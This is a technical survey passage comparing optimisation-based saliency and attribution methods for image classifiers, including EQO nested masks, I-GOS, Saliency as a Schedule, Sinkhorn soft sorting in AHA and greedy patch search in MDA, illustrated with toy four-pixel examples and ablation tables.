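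On the deletion score, FGVis reached 0.064 on both VGG16 and ResNet50, compared with 0.098 and 0.108 for RISE. Wagner and colleagues credit the fine detail of their maps. But detailed maps can get low deletion scores for other reasons. In Zhang and Mcmillan's comparison on VGG16, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference to the original image, had the best deletion score (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). Scattered edits may be an efficient way to disrupt a network. Some of the detail may also come from the architecture. The FGVis masks for ResNet50 show a grid pattern that extends faintly beyond the object, which Wagner and colleagues don't explain.

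FGVis also needs more access to the network than the smoothness methods, which require only the derivative of the output with respect to the input image. FGVis has to record activations throughout the network and alter backpropagation at each nonlinearity, so it cannot run on a classifier that exposes only its outputs and input gradients. It also assumes that an activation of zero carries the least information. This is natural for rectified linear units, which output zero when they detect nothing, but it may not suit every kind of unit.

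## Optimising several nested masks

The insertion score evaluates a map with many different fractions of the pixels retained, whereas the surrogates so far run the classifier on one blended image at a time. A closer substitute uses one mask for each fraction in the score and maximises the average output over all the blended images. This average is still differentiable because each image is a blend. But the masks must be nested, each containing all the smaller ones, to form a single ranking, and masks optimised separately often aren't.

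### Why separate masks may not make a ranking

In the four-pixel image, where φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄, the best one-pixel mask keeps {3} and the best two-pixel mask keeps {1, 2}, so no ranking can produce both. The output averages 0.70 over the best masks for one to four pixels, and 0.65 over the masks from the best ranking.

Masks are nested when each one contains all the smaller ones. The top fractions of any ranking are nested. Conversely, a nested sequence of binary masks with one mask for each pixel count defines a ranking, because each step adds exactly one pixel. The best nested sequence here starts with {1} instead of {3}, which loses the output of 0.2 from {3} at one pixel but completes the pair at two.

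According to Møller and colleagues, this sacrifice is unnecessary under monotonicity, which means that the best set of n pixels always lies inside the best set of n + 1. One ranking then contains the best set of every size, so it also has the highest insertion score. They point out that monotonicity follows from the common assumption that the output is a sum of separate contributions from the pixels. If 0.35·x₁ + 0.35·x₂ replaced the product in the toy formula, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 would be best at every size. The product breaks the condition because neither pixel in the pair contributes anything without the other.

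Something similar happens on photographs when the mask for each area is optimised from scratch, as Fong and colleagues do. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, show that such masks can settle on different regions from one area to the next. For each photograph, they instead train a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and returns the pixel's mask value. Training runs for 4,000 rounds, each with an area drawn at random between 2.5% and 20% of the image. The same parameters produce the mask at every area, so the mask changes more gradually as the area grows. This does not guarantee nesting, because a mask could gradually shift across the photograph as it grows and lose some of its earlier pixels.

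### Ensemble Quantile Optimization, step by step

Zhang and Mcmillan build nesting into the masks themselves. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), uses the replaced fractions q = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so its five masks aim to keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It works through them in that order, with the smallest mask first. At each level the mask is

m_q = m_prev + δ_q, with every entry of δ_q ≥ 0

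where m_prev is the finished mask from the level before, or all zeros at the start, and δ_q is the increment that the new level adds. No entry of the increment can be negative, so a pixel never loses mask value as the retained area grows. The optimiser looks for the increment that minimises

−f( m_q⊙x + (1 − m_q)⊙R ) + β·A_q(m_q)

Here f is the logit of the class the network predicts for the original image, while later scoring uses the softmax probability. The area term A_q, with weight β = 0.1, keeps the mask close to its target of 1 − q. The first version of the method sets q to 1, so the target is an empty mask and the area term becomes the ordinary L1 penalty.

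Each step blends the photograph with a new random colour, runs the classifier and passes the gradient back to the increment, which Adam then updates. If the update pushes any entries of the increment below zero or any mask values above 1, a projection returns them to the allowed range. The optimiser takes 100 steps at each level, while the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. The learning rate resets at the next level, where the finished mask becomes the new m_prev.

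At the end, EQO averages the five masks into one attribution map. If the masks are exactly binary and have the intended areas, each pixel's value in this map is the share of masks that keep it. Pixels in the smallest mask get 1, pixels that enter at the second level get 0.8, and pixels that never enter get 0. Sorting the map therefore recovers the masks, with the top 10% of pixels forming the smallest mask, the top 30% forming the next one, and so on. The average output over the five masks then equals the map's insertion score on those five fractions. Sorting happens only during evaluation, so no gradient has to pass through it.

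Soft masks weaken this guarantee. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.4 and 0.3 in one mask and 0.5 and 0.9 in the next. Neither value has fallen, so the masks are nested in EQO's sense, but the pixels' order has reversed. Their averages, 0.45 and 0.6, rank them as the larger mask does, not as the smaller one does. However, soft masks can also break ties. Five nested binary masks sort 50,176 pixels into only six bands and leave the pixels within each band tied, while intermediate values can order them. That order affects any score computed on a finer grid than the five fractions.

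The procedure takes 500 gradient steps. Zhang and Mcmillan timed it at 1.58 seconds per map with one of their activation constraints switched on, compared with 33.5 seconds for extremal perturbations. These times are averages over the largest batches that fit in memory, so a photograph run alone may take longer.

### The cost of fixing the smallest mask first

EQO never revises a finished mask, so an early choice can make later masks worse. An example is the toy image with areas of one, two, three and four pixels and the best possible choice at each level.

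With binary masks, the first level keeps pixel 3, which has the highest output of any single pixel. The second level adds pixel 4, which brings the output to 0.3, because adding only one pixel of the pair would gain nothing. The pair comes last, so the order is 3, 4, 1, 2, which scores 0.45. Testing pixels one at a time gives the same losing order.

Soft masks recover part of the loss. The first level again keeps pixel 3, but the second can divide its extra area between pixels 1 and 2. The mask (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) has an output of 0.375, which beats the 0.3 from adding pixel 4. The third level completes the pair. The four masks average to (0.625, 0.625, 1, 0.25), giving the order 3, 1, 2, 4 and an insertion score of 0.575. EQO's own five fractions lead to the same order:

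| Replaced fraction | Retained area, in pixels | Best mask that contains the previous one | Blended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | (0, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | (0, 0, 1, 0.2) | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | (0.4, 0.4, 1, 0.2) | 0.332 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | (0.8, 0.8, 1, 0.2) | 0.668 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | (1, 1, 1, 0.6) | 0.96 |

Gradient descent could still give worse results than this table shows. The derivative for each pixel in the pair is 0.7 times the other pixel's current value, so it exceeds pixel 4's derivative of 0.1 only when that value is above about 0.14. If the increment starts at zero, descent fills in pixel 4 first.

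The optimiser loses score because it finishes one level before optimising the next. Nesting doesn't cause the loss, since the best ranking is nested too. If the optimiser chose all four soft masks together, the best sequence would start with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This mask's output is 0.175, slightly less than that of pixel 3 alone, but it allows the second mask to be (1, 1, 0, 0), whose output is 0.7. The averaged map ranks that pair of pixels first and scores 0.65.

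Working from the largest mask down would also solve this example, but fails on others. With three pixels and φ = 0.9·max(x₁, x₂·x₃) + 0.05·x₂ + 0.05·x₃, pixel 1 alone provides nearly the same evidence as the other two together. Removing pixel 1 from the full image does not change φ, so this method removes it first and ranks it last. The resulting order 2, 3, 1 scores 0.683, while the order 1, 2, 3 scores 0.95.

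It is hard to say how often EQO makes this mistake on photographs. Its smallest mask keeps about 5,000 of 50,176 pixels (10%), enough for many complete object parts, so all the evidence that belongs together may fit at the first level. The risk is greater when a network responds only to a larger region. Extremal perturbations often needed 20% of a photograph to reach the full image's score.

### Ablations on VGG16

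Zhang and Mcmillan changed one part of the method at a time and recomputed the scores on ImageNet photographs. In all these runs, they used VGG16 and their value-matching (VM) constraint, which blocks updates that move an internal activation away from its value on the original image.

| Variant | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: five levels, β = 0.1, 100 steps per level | 0.512 | 0.117 |
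| Three levels | 0.509 | 0.107 |
| Nine levels | 0.532 | 0.125 |
| β = 1 | 0.513 | 0.113 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.131 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.148 |
| 50 steps per level | 0.491 | 0.088 |
| 300 steps per level | 0.518 | 0.129 |
| L1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.328 | 0.226 |
| L1 penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.464 | 0.147 |
| L1 penalty, weight 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.102 |
| No area term | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| Binary masks with straight-through gradients | 0.128 | 0.228 |
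| Deletion as the objective | 0.145 | 0.489 |

The area target matters most, and removing it cuts the insertion score by three quarters. A plain L1 penalty recovers most of the loss, reaching 0.464, at the best of the three weights Zhang and Mcmillan tried, but it does much worse when the weight is ten times larger or smaller. EQO's weight can vary from 0.01 to 1 with almost no effect on insertion. Much of EQO's advantage over a simple penalty may therefore be that it needs less tuning, especially since an L1 weight between the three tested could do better.

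The number of levels has a modest effect on insertion. Three levels do about as well as five, and nine add 0.020. The nine-level run also takes 900 steps instead of 500, but doubling the steps at five levels raises insertion only to 0.516, so the finer grid probably accounts for most of the gain. All three grids start with a mask that keeps 10% of the image, so the comparison can't show whether a smaller or larger first mask would lead to better choices later.

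No variant keeps the five levels and drops only the nesting, so the table does not show how much nesting contributes. The first version's one-map test doesn't show this either, because it removed the area term as well as four of the five maps.

Longer optimisation improves insertion but worsens deletion. Going from 50 to 300 steps per level raises insertion from 0.491 to 0.518 and deletion from 0.088 to 0.129. The toy image shows the same conflict. Someone who stops the optimiser early may be unknowingly favouring deletion over insertion.

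The straight-through variant keeps the masks binary and smooths the step function only in the backward pass. Insertion drops to 0.128, even though the classifier then receives only sharp images like those the score uses, which should bring the surrogate closer to the score.

The toy image suggests one reason. When a binary mask keeps only pixel 3, the derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 are both zero, so the gradient gives no indication that the pair matters. If a soft mask also keeps 30% of pixels 1 and 2, their derivatives are both 0.21, twice that of pixel 4. Partly kept pixels make the surrogate less like the score, but they produce gradients for pixels that matter in combination. Zhang and Mcmillan similarly conclude that continuous masks are easier to optimise. They report only one straight-through configuration, so a better-tuned version might reduce the gap.

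### Why optimising deletion made deletion worse

The last row of the table is odd because optimising for deletion makes the deletion score about four times worse, raising it from 0.117 to 0.489. Zhang and Mcmillan report this result but do not explain it.

The activation constraint is a likely cause. A deletion mask has to push the activations of features that support the class below their values on the original image, but VM sets the gradients that would do this to zero. The constraint doesn't conflict with insertion in this way, because the masked image starts far from the original and restoring evidence usually brings the activations back towards their original values.

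Suppose one hidden unit in the toy classifier computes x₁·x₂, while pixels 3 and 4 affect the output directly. On the original image the unit's activation is 1, and VM blocks any update that would lower it. This makes the derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 zero, so the optimiser removes pixel 3, then pixel 4, and finally pixels 1 and 2. That order has a deletion score of 0.375.

The two scores in that row also look like the default scores swapped. If insertion and deletion use the same reference, reversing the pixel ranking of the deletion-optimised map would give an insertion score of about 0.49 and a deletion score of about 0.15, close to the default's 0.512 and 0.117. This pattern could come from an optimiser that can remove only unimportant pixels and so ranks them highest, or from a reversed sign somewhere in the procedure. Running the deletion objective without VM would help distinguish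 these explanations, but the table doesn't include that run.

Deletion is not hard to optimise in general. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) reports a deletion score on VGG19 of 0.048 for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks without an activation constraint, and 0.034 for its own method.

### I-GOS and gradients from scaled masks

That method, I-GOS, also uses a sequence of masks, but only to choose a better direction for improving one mask. It keeps Fong and Vedaldi's deletion objective, with its area and smoothness penalties, and replaces the gradient of the class score with an average:

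(1/S) · Σₛ ∂f( blend of x and R under (s/S)·M ) / ∂M, for s = 1, …, S

S is usually 20, so the classifier runs on masks at 5%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the current mask's strength. The scaled masks are nested, because every value is at least as large as in the previous mask, and they all have the same pixel ranking.

The averaging helps when a photograph contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the class score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), so that either pixel is enough. On the full image, fading one pixel slightly changes nothing, so both derivatives are zero and ordinary gradient descent on the deletion game has no gradient to indicate which pixels to remove. At 5% to 45% strength, the two pixels sum to less than 1 and both derivatives are positive, so nine of the 20 scaled masks show that the pixels matter.

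Averaging does not help with every combination. Qi and colleagues prove that if the score is quadratic with its minimum at the reference, the average is the ordinary gradient, rescaled. For the product x₁·x₂ in the toy formula, averaging over 20 masks multiplies the derivatives by 0.525 and adds no information about the pair.

Each averaged gradient needs 20 backward passes, so I-GOS uses a line search to make more progress with each one, starting with a large step and shrinking it until the objective falls by enough. I-GOS needed 13 iterations on average, and a full-resolution map took 6.1 seconds on ResNet50, compared with 17.0 seconds for Fong and Vedaldi's method, which ran for up to 500 iterations. I-GOS also adds different random noise to the photograph at each scale to make false responses harder to exploit.

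Qi and colleagues tested the parts separately on VGG19. The table gives the scores for masks of 224 by 224 values.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| I-GOS with a fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 |
| I-GOS without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |

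Without noise, I-GOS has almost the same insertion score as the older method and a worse deletion score, so the averaged gradient and the line search bring little benefit by themselves at this resolution. They help more on a coarse 28 by 28 mask, where I-GOS without noise scores 0.563 on insertion, compared with 0.534 for the older method. I-GOS also reached a lower value of the shared objective at all three pairs of penalty weights tested on the coarse mask, so its search works better as an optimiser.

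Removing the smoothness penalty improves the deletion score slightly but worsens the insertion score by 0.15. Qi and colleagues explain that an adversarial mask can lower the class score by removing irrelevant pixels, but those pixels alone do not produce the class. They treat a good insertion score as a sign that a mask is not adversarial, and recommend reading the two scores together. The successor to their method, *iGOS++* (2020), criticises earlier mask optimisation for studying only the removal of evidence, and jointly optimises insertion and deletion.

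### A path through masks of every area

In *Saliency as a Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri object that the masks in I-GOS run only from the empty mask to the current one, never to the full image. Scaling the mask also fades the whole photograph uniformly instead of revealing it region by region. For a deletion mask, the missing part of the range is often short because the mask keeps most of the image. The fading is the more serious difference, since the insertion score never uses uniformly faded images.

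Their method, SaS, optimises a single array of unrestricted real numbers, the pre-mask, with one number per pixel. After smoothing it to get m̃, the method produces every mask from the same array:

m_k = σ( m̃ − t_k )

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 for large negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. Lowering the threshold t_k raises every value in the mask, so the masks are nested automatically. They all rank the pixels in the same order as m̃, which EQO's increments do not ensure. SaS uses 20 masks with equally spaced sizes, up to the full image. A numerical solver has to find the 20 thresholds again at every step because m̃ changes.

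The loss is minus the sum of the class logits over the 20 masked images. A deletion version applies 1 − m_k instead and minimises the logits, and a combined version adds both losses. No version has an area penalty. The optimiser can't lower the loss by keeping the whole image, because every path includes the full mask and the sizes of the other masks are fixed.

All the masks influence the pre-mask at every step, so the two-pixel mask can affect what the one-pixel mask keeps. For the toy image with four masks, a constant pre-mask and no smoothing, the mask values are 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 and 1. In the three masks that can still change, the derivative of the output is 0.35, 0.49 and 0.61 for each pixel in the pair, and 0.2 for pixel 3. The first step therefore moves the pair ahead of pixel 3, whereas EQO's smallest mask would have kept pixel 3.

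Those mask values reflect an unusual definition of size. SaS adds up the squares of the mask values, so a mask of 0.5 everywhere counts as a quarter of the image, the same as a sharp mask that keeps one pixel in four. This favours soft masks. In the toy image, a constant pre-mask has an average output of 0.668 over the four sizes even though it does not rank the pixels, while sharp masks in the best possible order average 0.65. Soft masks that reveal the pair first reach about 0.74, but a rise in the surrogate does not necessarily mean a better ranking.

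In the example that Singh and Namboodiri plot, the curve of class scores along the path rises during optimisation and develops a hump. The small masks include the relevant regions, so the larger ones can only add irrelevant pixels, which lower the score again. The curve for the porcupine photograph has a similar shape.

They evaluated the finished maps with 11 binary masks on small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two networks for each dataset. On CIFAR-100 with VGG16, SaS scored 0.677 on insertion and 0.151 on deletion. Guided backpropagation, the best of four other methods, scored 0.574 and 0.183. SaS came first in 15 of 18 comparisons, counting insertion, deletion and their difference separately. The three exceptions were all on MNIST.

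The four competitors were integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and two gradient methods, none of which optimises a mask. Singh and Namboodiri compared SaS with extremal perturbations and *iGOS++* only by showing example maps, so their scores do not separate the benefit of optimising a whole path from the benefit of optimising any mask. Zhang and Mcmillan's comparisons leave out SaS, and there is no direct test on real photographs of whether choosing all the masks together beats fixing the smallest first.

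## Optimising the ranking itself by soft sorting or search

EQO and SaS optimise masks and derive the ranking from them, whereas soft sorting and search optimise the ranking itself. Soft sorting replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation, so that the score has a gradient with respect to the map. Search needs no gradient because it tries different orders and keeps the ones that score well.

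### A ranking as a matrix

Take three pixels with map values 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. Pixel 2 ranks first, pixel 3 second and pixel 1 third. A matrix with one row for each rank and one column for each pixel records this order:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row and each column contains a single 1, because each pixel has exactly one rank and no two pixels share a rank. This is called a permutation matrix. Adding up its first k rows gives the mask for the top k pixels. The first row, (0, 1, 0), keeps only pixel 2, and the first two rows add up to (0, 1, 1).

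The entries of this matrix don't change until two map values swap order, so the gradient is still zero. A soft ranking lets the entries be any value between 0 and 1, as long as each row and each column still sums to one. A pixel can then be assigned 75% to rank 1 and 25% to rank 2. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic, and it can change gradually with the map.

### Sinkhorn normalisation

Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*, developed the method that Schinagl and colleagues use to turn an attribution map into such a matrix. Each rank first gets a target value. The targets are evenly spaced from 1 down to 1/N, so for three pixels they are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The similarity between rank r, with target p_r, and pixel j, with map value a_j, is

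L_rj = −(a_j − p_r)²

The similarity is 0 if the pixel's value equals the target and becomes more negative as the difference between them grows. The next step divides every similarity by a temperature τ and takes the exponential, which makes all the entries positive. Sinkhorn normalisation then divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats.

The similarities in the first row are −0.49, −0.01 and −0.16. Dividing them by τ = 0.1 and exponentiating gives 0.007, 0.905 and 0.202, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.007, 0.812 and 0.181. Once all three rows sum to one, the columns sum to 0.80, 1.16 and 1.04. Rescaling the columns to sum to one makes the row sums slightly wrong again, but the errors shrink with each round. Schinagl's group stops after 30 rounds.

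The table shows where the process ends at two temperatures, without added noise. Each cell lists the shares of pixels 1, 2 and 3.

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.014, 0.753, 0.233 | 0.268, 0.400, 0.332 |
| Rank 2 | 0.233, 0.233, 0.534 | 0.332, 0.332, 0.336 |
| Rank 3 | 0.753, 0.014, 0.233 | 0.400, 0.268, 0.332 |

At τ = 0.1, the correct pixel clearly has the largest share of each rank. At τ = 1, the three pixels share every rank almost equally.

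*Learn to Rank* defines its similarity matrix with one row per pixel, but its printed formula for the masks sums the rows as if each one were a rank. Anyone who implements both formulas as printed has to transpose the matrix in between.

### Accuracy against gradient

Mena and colleagues proved that Sinkhorn normalisation solves an optimisation problem. Among all doubly stochastic matrices P, it finds the one that maximises

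Σ P_rj · L_rj + τ · (entropy of P)

Entropy is highest when all entries are equal, so a high temperature τ makes the shares more even. As τ approaches zero, the solution approaches the permutation matrix that best matches pixels to ranks. This holds only if there is a single best match, which tied map values would prevent.

With two pixels, the result has a simple formula. If the higher map value exceeds the lower one by d, the higher pixel's share of rank 1 is σ(d/2τ), where σ is the sigmoid function. For d = 0.3:

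| τ | Share of rank 1 | Derivative of the share with respect to the pixel's map value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000015 |

At τ = 0.01 the soft ranking is nearly identical to the real one, but the gradient has almost vanished. At τ = 1 the gradient is usable, but it belongs to a score computed with masks that barely distinguish the two pixels. Mena's group describes the same trade-off. The best temperature depends on how far apart the map values are, so no single temperature suits every pair of pixels.

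The "Gumbel" in the name refers to random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which the method adds to the similarities before dividing by τ. Each draw can produce a different ranking, so the optimiser also tries orders other than the one the current map gives. For a choice among a few categories, adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total gives exact samples from the intended probabilities. There are N! possible rankings, too many to perturb separately, so Mena et al. add noise to the N² matrix entries instead and call this a heuristic.

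The noise is large compared with the similarities. Its standard deviation is about 1.28, while the similarities lie between −1 and 0 if the map values lie between 0 and 1. Unless the map's values are more widely spread, a single noisy ranking may depend more on chance than on the map.

### Soft top-k masks

As with a hard ranking, the first k rows of the soft matrix add up to a mask for the top k pixels. In the three-pixel example at τ = 0.1, the masks are (0.014, 0.753, 0.233), (0.247, 0.986, 0.767) and (1, 1, 1). The values in the k-th mask add up to k because each row sums to one, so soft sorting needs no area penalty. It also needs no separate rule to keep the masks nested, because adding a row never lowers a value.

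The soft insertion score is the classifier's average output over mixtures of the photograph and the reference image, each blended using one of the masks. Swapping the two images gives the soft deletion score. Both scores have a gradient with respect to the map, but both again use pixels that mix the two images.

In the four-pixel image, with φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄, a constant map gives four masks, whose values are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 at every pixel. The derivatives of the soft insertion score with respect to the four map values are in the ratio 2 : 2 : −1 : −3. The first step therefore raises the values of pixels 1 and 2 and lowers that of pixel 4 most, which moves the map towards the best ranking, 1, 2, 3, 4. This works because every mask keeps part of both pixel 1 and pixel 2.

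A low temperature can remove this advantage. Suppose the map starts with the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2, which has an insertion score of 0.45. Swapping pixels 3 and 4, or pixels 4 and 1, lowers the score to 0.425, and swapping pixels 1 and 2 changes nothing. If the masks are nearly binary, the optimiser responds only to the effects of such swaps, so the ranking stays the same. At a high temperature, the masks are close to those of a constant map, and pixels 1 and 2 rise in the ranking.

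### Training a network to predict the map

Schinagl's group uses soft sorting to train a neural network that predicts attribution maps, a method they call Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA). It is "amortized" because the network is trained once, which takes hours, and each new map then takes a single pass through it.

The network starts with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model whose parameters stay fixed. A trainable decoder combines features from four depths of DINOv3 with a learned vector for the requested class, and returns one number per pixel, so the same photograph can have different maps for "dog" and "cat". The classifier being explained also stays fixed.

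In each training step, the network predicts a map, and the program divides it into a grid of square regions and averages the values in each one. Soft sorting ranks these averages and produces masks, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph. The classifier then runs on the blended images. The loss to minimise is

λ_del · (soft deletion score) − λ_ins · (soft insertion score) + λ_reg · (isolated peaks)

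The first two weights are 1, and λ_reg is 0.0025. The last term penalises large squared differences between the map and a locally averaged copy of itself. Backpropagation passes the gradient through the classifier, the masks and the Sinkhorn steps to the decoder.

Using both scores helps in the four-pixel image. The combined objective, insertion minus deletion, is 0.475 for the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0.275 for 1, 3, 4, 2, the ranking with the best deletion score. It also removes the trap at 3, 4, 1, 2, because swapping pixels 4 and 1 raises the objective from 0.075 to 0.2. Removing pixel 1 lowers the model's output while pixel 2 is still present, which the deletion score reflects but the insertion score does not.

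### Why AHA sorts regions

Sorting all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image would require a matrix with about 2.5 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest grid in AHA has 28 by 28 regions, so its matrix has 614,656 entries, while the matrix for a 7 by 7 grid has 2,401.

The soft sorting method of Blondel and colleagues avoids the memory needed to store the full matrix, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of values. But a faster sort would not reduce the 50,176 classifier runs that each full-resolution score requires.

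Schinagl's group also sorts regions to reduce the risk of false responses, because regions of at least 8 by 8 pixels make it harder to build the fine patterns that trigger them. At every step, the program picks a new grid size between 7 and 28 and shifts the grid randomly so that the maps don't adapt to one set of boundaries.

Even 784 regions would need 784 runs for each score, so the program evaluates only 16 evenly spaced cut-offs. This requires 32 blended images for each photograph at each training step. In tests with 4, 8, 16 and 32 cut-offs, the insertion score improved as the number of cut-offs rose to 16 and hardly changed at 32.

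The group also varied the grid and the temperature, using correctly classified photographs and the difference between the ordinary insertion and deletion scores.

| Setting | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Random grid from 7 to 28, τ = 1 | 0.715 |
| Fixed 7 by 7 grid | 0.671 |
| Fixed 14 by 14 grid | 0.698 |
| Fixed 28 by 28 grid | 0.710 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.703 |
| τ = 1.5 | 0.710 |
| τ = 2 | 0.708 |

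Random grids score only 0.005 higher than the fixed 28 by 28 grid, so most of the benefit comes from having small enough regions.

AHA's finished maps have a value for every pixel and follow the outlines of objects closely, although the training loss depends only on averages over regions. The randomly shifted grids overlap in different ways, which gives the network some information about detail smaller than a region. But some of the sharp outlines may come from DINOv3's features, since a smooth map with the right regional averages would have nearly the same loss.

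### Near-ties and the size of the map values

Unlike the real scores, the soft scores depend on how far apart the map's values are. The maps (0.3, 0.9, 0.6) and (0.59, 0.61, 0.60) rank their three pixels identically, but at τ = 0.1 the top-one mask is (0.014, 0.753, 0.233) for the first map and (0.311, 0.356, 0.333) for the second. The second map's values are nearly tied, so its mask barely favours any pixel.

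Expanding the similarity gives −a_j² − p_r² + 2·a_j·p_r. The first term depends only on the pixel and the second only on the rank, so normalising the rows and columns cancels both and leaves only 2·a_j·p_r/τ. Without noise, doubling every map value therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature, while adding ten to every value has no effect. This may be why temperature made so little difference in the table above, since a network can offset a higher temperature by spreading its values further apart.

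Schinagl and colleagues argue that training discourages the network from producing diffuse maps, even though only the order of the values matters. When values are nearly tied, they say, the masks become ambiguous and the deletion and insertion curves flatten, so training rewards a clear separation between regions.

This argument usually holds, but the four-pixel image has an exception. If pixels 1 and 2 have equal values far above the other two, they share ranks 1 and 2 equally and the first mask is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The soft insertion score is then 0.694, higher than the 0.65 for clearly separated values, so insertion alone would reward a tie between the most important pixels. The soft deletion score worsens by the same amount, from 0.175 to 0.219, so the combined loss is the same with or without the tie.

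### Refining a map for one photograph

A trained network may miss what is special about a new photograph, so AHA can continue training its decoder for a few steps on that photograph alone, using the same loss but no noise. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, three such steps raised the average insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649 and lowered the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.122. Further steps brought smaller gains.

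Refinement also helps when a network trained to explain one classifier is used to explain a related one. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while ViT-B/32 uses 49 larger ones. Without refinement, a network trained for ViT-B/32 reached an insertion-minus-deletion difference of 0.650 when it explained ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for a network trained for ViT-B/16. Three refinement steps raised the first network's score to 0.739, though refinement also improves the network trained for ViT-B/16.

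Another learned method, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), was designed for language models and has been tested on ViT-B/16 only once, with a photograph of a dog and a cat. It ranked the 196 patches by how much they favoured the dog's class over the cat's, filling each removed patch with its own mean colour. The paper presents the result only as evidence that the algorithm also runs on vision transformers.

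### Greedy search over patches

Search evaluates actual patch orders on images in which every patch is either original or replaced, so it needs no soft masks. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers who judge maps by insertion and deletion scores don't use those scores to make the maps. Their method, MDA, ranks the patches of a vision transformer in two passes.

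The first pass starts from a blurred photograph. It tries restoring each patch in turn, keeps the one that raises the class probability most, and repeats. It stops when the probability reaches 90% of its value on the original photograph. In a test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, it restored an average of 48 of the 196 patches.

The second pass ranks the remaining patches. It starts from a black image and repeatedly restores the patch that leaves the class probability lowest. The patches restored first are the least important, so reversing the order gives their ranking. The patches from the first pass stay at the top of the overall ranking.

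Working backwards helps when a photograph contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the toy formula had 0.7·max(x₁, x₂) instead of 0.7·x₁·x₂, so either pixel was enough. Greedy removal from the full image would remove pixels 3 and 4 first, because removing only one of the pair changes nothing, and the deletion score would be 0.55. Working backwards restores the least useful pixels first, so the pair is restored last. Reversing that order removes the pair first and gives a score of 0.35.

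In the original toy image, MDA's first pass makes the same mistake as EQO with binary masks and ranks the pixels 3, 4, 1, 2. The output reaches 90% of its full value only when the first pass has restored every pixel, so the second pass has nothing left to rank.

A full greedy ranking of 196 patches takes 19,306 runs of the classifier. To reduce the number of runs, Walker and colleagues start with a ranking from Bi-Attn, a fast attention-based method, and test only the 28 most promising patches at each step. This needs fewer than 5,500 runs but can miss a patch that Bi-Attn misranked. The reduced search still took 13.3 seconds per photograph on ViT-B/16 and 1.1 seconds on ViT-B/32. For single pixels, a full greedy search would need about 1.26 billion runs.

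The order alone doesn't determine how large each patch's map value should be. MDA takes the values from a smooth curve that is close to the observed outputs and whose steps never increase from one rank to the next, then adjusts the steps slightly to break ties. The actual rises in output as each patch joins the image can contradict the order. In the toy image, the best order produces rises of 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so using them as map values would move pixel 1 from first to last. The fitted sizes affect measures that depend on the size of map values, but not insertion or deletion.

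On 5,000 photographs, MDA reached an insertion score of 0.856, compared with 0.761 for the best of seven other methods. Its deletion score of 0.232 was worse than that method's 0.196. Walker's group says this is because the first pass chooses the top patches for insertion alone, and the second pass cannot change them.

### Submodular selection and its guarantee

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any given number of regions if the objective meets two conditions. It must never fall as regions are added, and it must be submodular, meaning that a region adds less when more of the image is already present. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this result for attribution.

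Their objective is neither the insertion nor the deletion score. It adds up four terms with equal weights:

- how certain a specially trained network is about the selected regions,
- how different the regions are from one another,
- how closely their combined features match the target,
- how little the features of the remaining image match it.

The guarantee requires an objective that never falls as regions are added. It therefore depends heavily on the assumption that every added region "is contributing to model interpretation". The second term, for instance, adds up each region's distance to its nearest neighbour in feature space. If two regions have features at right angles, the term is 2. Adding a third region halfway between them brings every nearest neighbour closer and lowers the term to 0.88.

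The classifier's output isn't submodular either when pixels raise it more together than separately, as the pair does in the toy image. After three steps, greedy insertion reaches an output of 0.3, while the best choice gives 0.9. That is 33% of the best output, far below the 63% guarantee.

The search still improved existing maps. Chen and colleagues first grouped each image's patches into 25 regions using HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output. On 600 bird photographs, the search then raised the insertion score from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered the deletion score from 0.065 to 0.061.

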